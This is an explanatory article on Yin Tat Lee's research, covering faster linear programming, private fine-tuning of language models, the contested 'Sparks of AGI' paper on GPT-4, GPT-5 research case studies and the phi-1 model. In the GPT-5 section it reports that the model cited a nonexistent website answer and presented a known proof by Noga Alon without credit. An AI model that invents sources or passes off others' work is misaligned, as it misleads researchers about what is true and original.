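# Yin Tat Lee's work on emergent capability in language models

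## From optimization theory to language models

Yin Tat Lee is a theoretical computer scientist who works mainly on convex optimization, the study of quickly finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Since 2021 he has also co-written papers on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), Lee and his co-authors called OpenAI's GPT-4 an early form of general intelligence. In papers on Phi, a family of small Microsoft models, they argued that better training data can replace much of the size such models usually need. Both lines of work relate to what researchers call emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

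### Career

Lee earned a bachelor's degree at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in 2012 and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2016, according to the CUHK mathematics department's page *LEE Yin Tat*. He wrote his thesis, *Faster algorithms for convex and combinatorial optimization*, in MIT's mathematics department under Jonathan Kelner. In 2017 he joined the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school. In 2018 the Mathematical Optimization Society gave the thesis its Tucker Prize, for the best doctoral thesis in optimization over three years, according to the Allen School's *Yin Tat Lee and Thomas Rothvoss honored for significant contributions*.

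Microsoft made Lee a Faculty Fellow in 2019. In 2020 the Allen School described him as a visiting researcher at Microsoft Research, and an undated Microsoft profile, *Yin Tat Lee*, lists him as a Principal Researcher there. By 20 November 2025 he was at OpenAI, the affiliation given for him in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025). His name also appears in the author list of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, as cited in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026).

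The public record of Lee's views on AI consists of joint papers, whose claims belong to all their authors. A co-author's interview is not evidence of what Lee thinks. Lee has no section under his name in the GPT-5 collection, although most of its sections name their writers. He spoke for himself when he won the Microsoft fellowship, but about theory. In the Allen School's *Yin Tat Lee receives Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship*, he compared theoretical computer scientists to particle physicists: "instead of understanding the limits of physics, we understand the limits of computation."

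### Faster linear programming

Linear programming is the problem of choosing values for a set of variables so that a total cost comes out as low as possible while a set of constraints holds. Cost and constraints must all be linear, which means that the variables never multiply one another. A grain merchant who decides how many tonnes to send from each silo to each mill, with a price per tonne on every road and a limit at every silo, has a linear program to solve. In symbols:

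$$\min_x \; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \ge b$$

Here $x$ lists the $n$ variables, and $c$ lists their weights in the total to be minimized. Each of the $m$ rows of the matrix $A$, with the matching entry of $b$, defines one constraint. Geometrically, each constraint is a flat wall, and the points that satisfy all of them fill a solid with flat faces. The point with the smallest total lies on the surface, usually at a corner.

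Interior-point methods reach that corner through the inside of the solid. They add to the cost a barrier, a function that shoots up to infinity near the walls, and minimize the sum:

$$f_t(x) = t \cdot c^\top x - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\,(Ax - b)_i$$

When $t$ is small, the barrier dominates and the minimum is deep inside the feasible region. The method finds this minimum approximately, raises $t$ by a fixed fraction, and starts looking for the new minimum from the old one. As $t$ grows, the objective gets more weight and the minimum moves toward the best corner. Each round is mostly spent solving a system of linear equations, so the total running time depends largely on the number of rounds.

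In *Path Finding I*, Lee and Sidford (2013) list the main bounds since 1984 on the number of rounds the method needs. To see how much these bounds differ, consider a program with 1,000,000 constraints and 10,000 variables. Suppose the rank of $A$, the number of its independent columns, is also 10,000, the largest it can be. The counts of rounds leave out constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for the length of the input numbers.

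| Method | Rounds grow like | In the example | Work in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmarkar, 1984 | $m$ | 1,000,000 | one linear system |
| Renegar, 1980s | $\sqrt{m}$ | 1,000 | one linear system |
| Vaidya, 1989 | $(m \cdot \text{rank})^{1/4}$ | about 316 | costlier matrix computations |
| Nesterov and Nemirovski, 1994 | $\sqrt{\text{rank}}$ | 100 | volumes of high-dimensional solids |
| Lee and Sidford, 2013 | $\sqrt{\text{rank}}$ | 100 | a few linear systems |

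Nesterov and Nemirovski had proved that a barrier with the best rate exists, but computing it is harder than solving the original program. For two decades, it seemed that using fewer rounds always meant doing more computation in each one. Lee and Aaron Sidford, then both at MIT, achieved the lower number of rounds with about as much computation per round as Renegar's method.

Their idea starts from a defect in the usual barrier. Write one constraint down twice. The solid does not change, but the barrier does, because that wall now pushes twice as hard. Enough repetitions can slow the method down, and other researchers had already built examples with carefully duplicated constraints on which the usual barrier really does need about $\sqrt{m}$ rounds. So there is no good reason to count all walls equally. Lee and Sidford gave each one a weight $w_i$ and changed the weights along the way:

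$$\phi(x, w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \log\,(Ax - b)_i$$

Good weights have a small total while giving no single constraint too much influence. When $A$ describes a network, choosing the weights can be understood as placing a resistor on every edge and setting the resistances so that the effective resistance across each edge is the same. Computing ideal weights exactly in every round would take too much computation, so the algorithm moves the point and the weights together, keeping the point close to the current minimum and the weights close to their ideal values. The number of rounds then depends on the dimension of the solid rather than the number of constraints that describe it.

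This doesn't show how fast the method runs on an actual computer. In the main theorem of the journal version, Lee and Sidford (2019), *Solving Linear Programs with Sqrt(rank) Linear System Solves*, the bound on total work multiplies $\sqrt{n}$ by the thirteenth power of $\log m$. For a million constraints, that power alone exceeds a hundred trillion, far more than the tenfold saving in the example. Worst-case bounds of this kind can greatly overstate the real work, so the figure doesn't predict actual running time either. The method substantially improved how running time grows with problem size. In the abstract of the thesis, Lee called it the first improvement in the running time of linear programming in 25 years. It also gave a faster algorithm for maximum flow, the problem of pushing as much as possible through a network with limited capacities. On dense networks, this algorithm beat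 a record that Andrew Goldberg and Satish Rao had set in 1998.

### Fine-tuning with privacy

Lee's early work on language models addressed a similar puzzle, in which a penalty seemed bound to grow with the size of the problem. A language model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Its training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (or, in some older models, tokens that the trainers have hidden). Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Researchers fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model improves with more parameters, data or computation.

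The data for fine-tuning may well be private: emails, say, or customers' chats. Models can memorize such text, and attackers have recovered training examples from finished models. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in the data of one person. A randomized training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

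$$\Pr(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta$$

When both numbers are near zero, one can learn almost nothing from the finished model about whether a given person's data was used to train it. A larger $\varepsilon$ lets the probabilities differ more, and $\delta$ allows a small additional difference.

In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), a team of twelve that included Lee, worked mostly at $\varepsilon = 6.7$, with $\delta$ at one in 100,000 or one in a million. Since $e^{6.7}$ is about 800, an outcome may, in the worst case, be up to about 800 times as likely with a person's data as without it. That limit is high, but by the field's standards it is still a serious guarantee. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) call $\varepsilon$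 values of 3 and 8 stringent and mention an earlier study of private fine-tuning with values of at least 100.

The standard way to meet the definition is a modified form of gradient descent. In ordinary training, the program draws a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which gives the direction in which to move the parameters so as to reduce the error on that example. It then moves the parameters along the average. The private version adds three things:

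1. Clipping. If an example's gradient $g_i$ is longer than a threshold $C$, the program shrinks it to that length, replacing it with $g_i \cdot \min(1, C/\lVert g_i \rVert)$. This caps the pull of any one example.
2. Noise. The program sums the clipped gradients and adds a random Gaussian number, with standard deviation $\sigma C$, to every coordinate. Only then does it divide by the batch size and take the step. The noise masks whether a particular example was in the batch.
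3. Accounting. Every step leaks a little. From $\sigma$, the number of steps and the fraction of the dataset in each batch, an accounting method works out the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of the whole run. In practice one usually fixes the budget first and derives $\sigma$ from it.

Lee also worked on the privacy accounting. He wrote "Numerical composition of differential privacy" (2021) with Sivakanth Gopi and Lukas Wutschitz, according to the bibliography of *Privately Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2022). Yu and colleagues used the 2021 paper's method. They kept the noise level of an earlier paper that had reported $\varepsilon = 8$ and could report 6.7, mainly because the new method gives a tighter bound on the total privacy loss.

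The noise added in this recipe has one component per parameter, so with $p$ parameters its total length grows like $\sigma C \sqrt{p}$, while no clipped gradient is longer than $C$. A bigger model therefore gets more noise for the same signal. In the 2021 paper, Yu and colleagues addressed this by training far fewer parameters. Their best-performing variant on the larger model was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and adds to it a product $LR$ of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, that means training 32,000 numbers instead of a million. On RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, they trained the equivalent of 0.94% of them, which cuts the length of the noise about tenfold. They also expected freezing the original weights to help, because noise can then disturb the model only along the few new directions,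 leaving most of what it learned in pretraining intact.

They tested the method on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. The figures are the percentages of questions RoBERTa-Large answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Task | Not private | Private, $\varepsilon = 6.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | does one sentence follow from another? | 90.2 | 87.8 |
| SST-2 | is a film review positive? | 96.4 | 95.3 |
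| QQP | do two questions ask the same thing? | 92.2 | 87.4 |
| QNLI | does a sentence answer a question? | 94.7 | 90.8 |
| Average | | 93.4 | 90.3 |

Private training lowered the average score by about three points, and the QQP score by nearly five. The best earlier private result on these four tests averaged 83.9, though with a smaller model. A comparison on RoBERTa-Base, which has 125 million parameters, made the case for training few parameters look overwhelming, since private training of all parameters averaged 68.5 and private LoRA averaged 87.2.

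That comparison did not hold up, because Li, Tramèr and colleagues, working at the same time, trained all the parameters privately and did about as well. They used larger batches, a higher learning rate and a lower clipping threshold than is usual for fine-tuning. Large batches dilute the noise because the program adds it once per batch. They also recast classification as filling in a missing word, which is close to what RoBERTa does in pretraining. At $\varepsilon = 8$ (about 7 by the tighter accounting), they scored 87.0 on MNLI and 91.1 on QNLI, compared with 87.8 and 90.8 for LoRA.

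Training fewer parameters did not reliably help either. On a task of turning tables into sentences, a method that trains about 10 million of GPT-2's 125 million parameters scored 49.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with 63.2 for training all of them. LoRA, which trained 0.15 million, scored 63.4. The same authors traced poor results for full training in an earlier paper to a bug in low-precision arithmetic. Yu and colleagues accepted the correction in a revised version and attributed their own low figures to badly chosen settings and precision problems. Their remaining argument for LoRA is mostly practical. In their tests, it used 6.1 gigabytes of memory and took 271 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 27.9 gigabytes and 715 seconds for full private training.

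But now there was a puzzle. If noise grows with the number of parameters, why does training all of them do no harm? Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, again with Lee among the authors, looked at how the gradient spreads over the available directions. Let $G_k$ bound the length of whatever remains of the gradient after one removes a well-chosen set of $k$ directions. Earlier worst-case bounds on the error of private training grew like the square root of the number of parameters. The team proved that if $G_k \le G_0 k^{-c}$ for some $c > 1/2$, then the excess error is at most of order

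$$G_0 D \left( \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n} \right)^{2c/(1+2c)}$$

where $n$ is now the number of training examples and $D$ bounds the distance from the starting point to the optimum. The number of parameters has dropped out. Roughly speaking, noise in a direction along which the error barely changes moves the parameters without doing much damage. The authors describe their condition as a generalized notion of rank, so the quantity that governs Lee's linear programming result turns up here in a looser form.

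The proof covers convex problems, but training a language model is not convex, so the evidence for language models is experimental. The team privately fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of RoBERTa, on the film reviews and reached about 90% accuracy, against 92% without privacy. They recorded the gradients over 2,000 updates and extracted the main directions. Then they trained the model again, keeping only the part of each gradient in the top 10, 20 or 100 directions but leaving the noise in all 7 million dimensions. With 100 directions, the model recovered its original performance.

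This is good evidence that the useful signal is low-dimensional, at least for one small model on one easy task, but it does not show that the theorem applies. The experiment measured how fast the strength of individual directions falls off. The theorem requires a bound on the combined strength of all the remaining directions, which can be large even if each one is weak. Li, Liu and colleagues say they have not fully validated this condition.

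These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. The pretraining text came from the open web, which can also contain personal information, but Yu and colleagues did not address that risk because the pretrained models were already public. Two of Lee's co-authors on these papers, Da Yu and Daogao Liu, later worked on "VaultGemma: A differentially private Gemma model" (2025), which *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) cites alongside the 2021 paper.

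Larger pretrained models did better under private training, regardless of how many parameters the researchers updated. On MNLI, Yu and colleagues found that privacy lowered RoBERTa-Base's score by 4.1 points and RoBERTa-Large's by 2.4. On a text-generation task, the loss in BLEU shrank from 5.1 points for a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters to 4.3 for one with 1.5 billion. They called this quite surprising, since private training adds more noise to a larger model. The models in each comparison differed in size but were pretrained on the same text. In the Phi papers, Lee and different co-authors later kept the models small and changed the training text.

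## The claim that GPT-4 showed general intelligence

Before the Phi papers, Lee worked on a more contested study of a very large model built by others, OpenAI's GPT-4. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which Microsoft released in March 2023, describes experiments that Sébastien Bubeck, Lee and their co-authors ran on an early version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could handle a broad range of problems, as people do, rather than only chess or the shapes of proteins. The paper's conclusion was that GPT-4 was "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of such a system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted and attacked that conclusion the next day.

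*Where AI evolves from here* (Axios, 2023) quotes their main evidence, which was that GPT-4 could solve "novel and difficult tasks" in fields from mathematics and coding to medicine, law and psychology without special prompting. They added that it came strikingly close to human performance on all of these tasks and often far outdid earlier models such as ChatGPT.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 researchers, who described it as a very general mental capability that includes, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The team chose topics that roughly covered this list, with code and mathematics for abstract reasoning, and games and software tools for planning and learning.

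Put as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. The tasks were new to GPT-4, so it could not simply have recalled the answers.
2. The tasks were varied enough to cover most of what the definition lists.
3. Success on many new and varied tasks shows a general ability, and not just a large stock of separate tricks.

If all three premises hold, GPT-4 had general intelligence to some degree. But "to some degree" is so loose that no result would clearly have counted against the claim. Marcus asked whether a calculator, Siri or the 1960s chat program ELIZA might also be an early and incomplete AGI. That is a little unfair, since a calculator fails the second premise, but he was right that the authors set no threshold.

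### A unicorn and nine eggs

In one test, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a program that draws a unicorn. *A test of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 article by Eisenstein in *Nature*, describes the result as a crude assortment of geometric shapes. The researchers then heavily altered the program, deleting the horn, and asked GPT-4 to revise the new code so that the unicorn was whole again. GPT-4 succeeded, which required finding the code that drew the head and working out where and at what angle to add a horn. Bubeck told Eisenstein that this was "undeniable evidence" of reasoning.

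This test is better than it looks because the researchers made the altered program themselves, so GPT-4 could hardly have memorized it. But one repaired drawing is too little evidence to justify the word "undeniable." Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many programs for drawing animals were in the training data, or how closely they resembled this one. A more convincing test would remove a part, such as a tail or a wheel, from each of a few hundred drawings and count the successful repairs.

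In another test, GPT-4 had to explain how to pile up a laptop, a bottle, a book, a nail and nine eggs so that nothing would fall. Part of its answer, quoted in *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023, *MIT Technology Review*), was to lay the laptop on top of the eggs, where its flat, rigid surface would make a platform for the next layer. This is sensible advice that one wouldn't expect to find ready-made on the internet.

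Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, tried a variation with a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow. GPT-4 proposed sticking the toothpick in the pudding, putting the marshmallow on the toothpick and balancing the full glass on the marshmallow, though it warned at the end that the stack might not be very stable.

Anyone who understood why the laptop goes on the eggs would not put a glass of water on a marshmallow, so Mitchell's result counts against reading the first answer as a sign of general physical sense. It doesn't show that the first answer was a fluke, since hers was also a single trial, with different objects. The two trials show that GPT-4 could get such problems right or absurdly wrong, but not how often it did either.

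### Were the tasks new?

Some of the tasks had familiar parts. One was to prove, in rhyming verse, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof is more than two thousand years old and appears in many textbooks, so GPT-4 only had to put it into rhyme.

Heaven reports a more worrying result from the engineer Horace He, who gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4 solved all ten posted before 2021, about when its training text ended, and none of the ten posted afterwards. Unless the later problems were much harder, its training text probably included the earlier ones or something very like them. OpenAI said it had checked that the exams it used did not appear in the training data, but a check for matching text can miss a close paraphrase.

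Marcus's main complaint was that outsiders couldn't settle the matter because OpenAI had disclosed neither the training data nor the model's design. He also passed on a warning from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training text. This weakens a point that GPT-4's defenders made against Marcus. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, GPT-4 solved 15 of his problems that had exposed failures in its predecessor, GPT-3. That may well be real progress, but problems already used to expose one model's failures are poor evidence of how well the next model can solve new ones.

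Researchers can test a model on new kinds of problems without seeing its training data. Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, took the pattern-completion puzzles common in IQ tests and recoded their shapes as numbers, in a format he had never seen before. On some of his tests of reasoning by analogy, GPT-3 beat a group of undergraduates. But it failed a problem that children solve easily, about moving gumballs from one bowl to another with a cardboard tube and similar objects. Webb's results make it hard to argue that such models only repeat what they have read. They also show that success on one task, even a new one, is a poor predictor of success on another.

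### From many tasks to a general ability

"Sparks" covered a wide range of subjects, which few critics disputed, but GPT-4's abilities had gaps. The paper devoted a section to the model's lack of planning, which it attributed to GPT-4 producing text one token at a time, with no chance to go back and revise. GPT-4 made mistakes on sums such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157. When the researchers told it to write down the intermediate steps first, accuracy rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200.

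GPT-4 also failed to write a poem whose last line was its first line in reverse, a task that requires choosing the opening with the ending in mind. Part of the trouble may have been with reversal as well as planning. In another test, the researchers supplied software functions that worked backwards, and GPT-4 used them as though they were the ordinary kind. Bubeck told Eisenstein that it couldn't solve a Sudoku either. It also had no long-term memory, and the researchers listed memory and continual learning among the things a fuller AGI would need.

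The 1994 definition of intelligence includes planning and learning from experience. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" reports that GPT-4 was weak at planning and could not learn from experience beyond the length of a conversation. Lee and his coauthors could reply that this is what "incomplete" means. Because the definition does not specify how many of the abilities are enough, nobody can refute that reply, or refute a critic who thinks planning is indispensable.

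Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Lucy Cheke, a psychologist at Cambridge, told Heaven that it is reasonable to test how well a system does a particular task, but not to base claims about general ability on the result. When a person passes an exam, we infer a good deal about what else they can do, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Nobody had shown that this was true of GPT-4's abilities, and the marshmallow example suggests it was not.

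Critics also drew general conclusions from a small number of examples. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), Konstantine Arkoudas gave the model 21 reasoning problems and concluded from its poor results that it was utterly incapable of reasoning. Failures on 21 problems can't establish that a model completely lacks an ability, just as a few dozen successes can't establish that it has a general one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* presents a more careful view, that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment, and that no single scale captures it. On that view, one should expect a capable system to fail sometimes at things people find obvious. Neither such failures alone nor a high score on one type of test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

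### What outsiders could check

Mitchell told Eisenstein that the experiments "are not reproducible" because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. Outsiders could type the same prompts into the public version, but other researchers found that GPT-4's behavior changed considerably between versions, so a different answer would prove little about the model in the paper.

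*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* also relies on hand-picked examples, as does the later phi-1 paper, which Lee co-wrote. This is reasonable for showing that a model can do something surprising, since one good example is enough, and nobody had much idea in early 2023 what to look for. But for a claim about general ability, it matters how many examples the team tried and left out. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe a common problem of this kind, in which researchers explore an open question and then present what they find as confirmation of a hypothesis. They argue that a vague concept such as AGI makes the problem worse, since it is hard to tell what the hypothesis was.

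Microsoft, Lee's employer, had invested heavily in OpenAI and stood to gain if people believed the claim. Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". That goes too far, since the paper describes GPT-4's failures at length. But the conflict of interest was real, and it mattered more than usual because readers had to take so much on trust.

They didn't have to take everything on trust. "Sparks" included a mathematical proof by GPT-4 that the authors called correct, and one reader objected that its hardest step was nonsense. Others supplied the missing line. If $g(x) > x^2$ and $g(y) \ge y^2$, then

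$$g(x) + g(y) > x^2 + y^2 \ge 2xy,$$

which contradicts an assumption made earlier in the proof. The reader withdrew the charge of error and called the proof incomplete instead. Nobody needed access to the early GPT-4 to have that argument.

Lee and his co-authors also discussed the harm such models might do, including misinformation, bias and effects on jobs, and warned of an "AI divide" between people with access to the technology and people without it. Marcus thought these dangers made the secrecy harder to excuse. He argued that as long as OpenAI and Microsoft withheld the details, only those two companies could address the risks they were exposing everyone else to.

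### The 1994 definition

The definition comes from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement drafted by Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist at the University of Delaware, and printed in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994. She was responding to critics of *The Bell Curve*, a book published that year in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued, among other things, that genes may explain part of the difference in average IQ between racial groups. Mainstream science now regards that view as discredited.

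The statement's 25 conclusions included the claims that intelligence tests measure intelligence well and are not culturally biased, that the heritability of IQ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and that the scores of black Americans center lower than those of white Americans. Gottfredson wrote that there was no definitive answer to why the scores differ. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, thought the arrangement of the points still led readers to a genetic explanation.

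The title also overstated the agreement she had found. She invited 131 researchers to sign, without letting them revise the text; 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 did not answer. Campbell counted ten experts in measurement among the signatories. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups, reported that at least 20 signatories, including Gottfredson, had received money from the Pioneer Fund, a white supremacist organization.

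In a one-sentence note titled *Linda Gottfredson*, published in April 2023, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason linked to the Center's page on her and pointed out that the definition in "Sparks" was hers. He left readers to draw the conclusion. His objection was presumably that citing a source lends it standing, and that "Sparks" could have taken a definition of intelligence from somewhere other than a defense of *The Bell Curve*. This is a reasonable complaint about scholarly judgment, but it has no bearing on whether GPT-4 could reason or plan, because the borrowed sentence does not mention race, heredity or IQ.

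The definition also has problems that don't depend on who wrote it. John Carroll, who had signed the statement, later reviewed experts' attempts to define intelligence and found no agreement among them. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that no definition can be neutral, because calling behavior intelligent is partly approving of it. They recall the history of racism and ableism in intelligence testing, and an old worry that the tests define what they are supposed to measure. Some of this applies only loosely to "Sparks", which did not claim to have measured an IQ. Their argument that whoever decides which tasks matter most also decides how close a model is to AGI applies more directly. A reader who cares more about reliable planning than fluent writing could accept every result in "Sparks" and still reject its conclusion.

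Later definitions haven't ended the argument. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that some researchers want to define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Older proposals include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which a chatbot can't do without a body. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist have argued in *Nature* that machines already have general intelligence by reasonable standards.

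### The GPT-5 case studies

In November 2025, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues published case studies of GPT-5's use in research. These were also selected examples, and some of the authors now worked for the company that makes the model. But they claimed less this time, describing their results as modest in scope and making no claim about general intelligence. More importantly, readers can check much of the evidence this time.

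Christian Coester of Oxford wrote one case study, on convex body chasing, a problem on which Lee had published several papers. A player sees convex regions (regions without dents or holes) one at a time and must move to a point in each before seeing the next, while trying to keep the total distance short. The competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio of that distance to the length of the shortest route for someone who knew all the regions in advance. In $d$ dimensions, the best possible ratio lies between $\sqrt{d}$ and $d$. Bubeck, Lee, Li and Sellke's *Competitively Chasing Convex Bodies* (2018) is among the works that led to this result.

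Coester asked GPT-5 about a natural strategy for the case in which each region lies inside the one before: always go to the point nearest the start. After 16 minutes it produced a counterexample in the plane. The regions force the player to zigzag across a line, at angles $\varphi_m = c/m$ on either side of it, for some small constant $c$. At distance $r$ from the start, each crossing adds about $2r\varphi_m$ to the route but increases $r$ only by a factor of about $1 + 2\varphi_m^2$. Since

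$$\sum_{m} \frac{1}{m} = \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{m} \frac{1}{m^2} < \infty,$$

the route grows without limit while the player never gets more than one unit from the start. One step of GPT-5's proof was wrong, and Coester replaced it with a single line of inequalities.

He then used GPT-5 to raise the lower limit for all strategies from $\sqrt{d}$ to

$$\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} \approx 1.11\sqrt{d},$$

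where the brackets mean rounding down. (In three and five dimensions the old limit is still the better one.) The main geometric idea was his, though he thinks a stray mention of $\pi/2$ in the model's displayed reasoning may have helped him to it. GPT-5 removed a technical obstacle and suggested splitting the space into planes, again with errors in the details. Coester could share some of the transcripts but not the one about the obstacle, because of the terms of his university's license.

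The collection also has better evidence of novelty, at least in one case. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a 2025 paper on gradient descent that was too recent to be in its training data. That version proved that a certain property holds for step sizes up to $1/L$, where $L$ measures how sharply the slope can change, and fails for some steps beyond $1.75/L$. The second version closed the gap by proving the property up to $1.75/L$. Without that version, GPT-5 Pro proved it up to $1.5/L$ in under 18 minutes, using a different proof, and Bubeck checked its reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web. He added that OpenAI's internal models had reached $1.75/L$ unaided. Outsiders could not test those models or the early GPT-4.

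A case study on clique-avoiding codes shows how easily even experts can be wrong about what is new. The problem concerns $n$ points, every two of them joined by a line. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years how many sets of lines are needed so that, for every group of two or more points, at least one set contains an odd number of the lines within the group. A simple argument showed that about $n$ sets are enough. GPT-5 first gave several faulty proofs that fewer would not suffice, and cited an answer on a website that did not exist. When the researchers challenged it, it gave an elegant and correct proof that at least $n/2$ sets, rounded down, are necessary. They then found, without its help, that this many are also sufficient.

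Guruswami and Gopalan were delighted with GPT-5's proof until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had made the same result public almost three years earlier. The proof was identical to his, and GPT-5 had not credited him. GPT-5 Pro found his paper immediately when it was queried later. The proof was still correct, but it was very weak evidence of original reasoning. Guruswami and Gopalan know this field well, and the question had seemed new to them. "Sparks" relies on the same kind of judgment about whether a task is new, for dozens of tasks in subjects from law to medicine.

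Selected cases still don't show how often a model succeeds, and the contributors did not all draw the same conclusion from them. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, found GPT-5 useful for finding references and refuting his own bad ideas. But he wrote in November 2025 that a model was not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. During 2026, general-purpose models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

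## Phi-1 and the abilities that appeared after fine-tuning

In June 2023, three months after "Sparks", Lee and several of his coauthors on that paper took part in a project on a very small model, phi-1. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which has 1.3 billion parameters and writes short Python programs. In *The Surprising Power of Small Language Models*, a talk on joint work with Lee and others, Javaheripi showed a figure from "Sparks" and asked whether smaller models could have such emergent abilities.

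### Textbook quality

Gunasekar and colleagues call training text "textbook quality" if it is clear, self-contained, instructive and balanced. They found that ordinary code from the web often isn't. Much of it depends on other files, only sets constants, or hides its one interesting step in a long, undocumented function. Some topics also appear far too often. They argue that better data can dramatically change the shape of scaling laws, so that a small model might match a much larger one.

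The idea came from *TinyStories* (2023) by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, who both went on to work on phi-1. Eldan, who came from pure mathematics, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The Tiny Model Revolution with Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li*, that he was frustrated because almost every idea about language models took an expensive experiment to check. So he and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large set of stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would know. Text that a model writes for training other models is called synthetic data, and its usual weakness is repetition. When Eldan asked only for short stories, about a fifth of them were about children scared of the slide at the park. To make the stories more varied, he and Li put a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words into every prompt, and often asked for a feature such as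 a bad ending.

Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned from these stories to write several consistent paragraphs with nearly perfect grammar. In one unfinished sentence used as a prompt, Alice was so tired when she got home that she went... A model with 2.5 million parameters added "to bed", while GPT-2 XL, which is 600 times larger and learned from web text, added "outside".

The stories in TinyStories were cleaner than web text and also covered a much narrower range of content. Eldan and Li intended this, because they suspected that the variety of the web is too much for small models to learn. Some of the apparent effect of quality may therefore be an effect of narrowness. The same applies to phi-1, which is mostly limited to Python.

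### The recipe

The team started with about 35 billion tokens of public code and programmers' questions and answers, in more than 35 million files and samples. GPT-4 rated roughly 100,000 of these for their educational value to a beginner. Rating all the Python code with GPT-4 would have cost around $1 million, according to Javaheripi, so the team used the ratings to train a random forest, a simple classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. The classifier predicted each file's rating from a numerical summary produced by CodeGen, an existing code model. This filtering left about 6 billion tokens. In the paper's example, the filter kept a set of functions for computing distances and rejected a long list of text editor settings.

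The team then used GPT-3.5 to write just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks, varying the topic and intended reader from prompt to prompt. They also used it to write about 880,000 exercises, some 180 million tokens in total, each consisting of a description of a function and the code for it. To vary the exercises, they constrained the function's name. They kept some details of these prompts secret for commercial reasons, so nobody outside Microsoft could repeat the work exactly.

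The team pretrained phi-1-base on the filtered code and the textbooks in less than four days, using eight graphics processors. The model went through the 7 billion tokens about eight times, for a total of slightly over 50 billion tokens. Seven more hours of fine-tuning on the exercises turned phi-1-base into phi-1. The team also trained a 350-million-parameter model the same way and named it phi-1-small.

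### What each ingredient added

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. For each problem, the model writes a function from a description, and automated tests check the code. The scores below are pass@1, the share of problems solved with a single attempt.

| Parameters | Training text | HumanEval | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | unfiltered code | 12.19% | 20 |
| 350 million | filtered code | 17.68% | 29 |
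| 350 million | filtered code and textbooks | 20.12% | 33 |
| 350 million (phi-1-small) | the same, then exercises | 45% | 74 |
| 1.3 billion (phi-1-base) | filtered code and textbooks | 29% | 48 |
| 1.3 billion (phi-1) | the same, then exercises | 50.6% | 83 |

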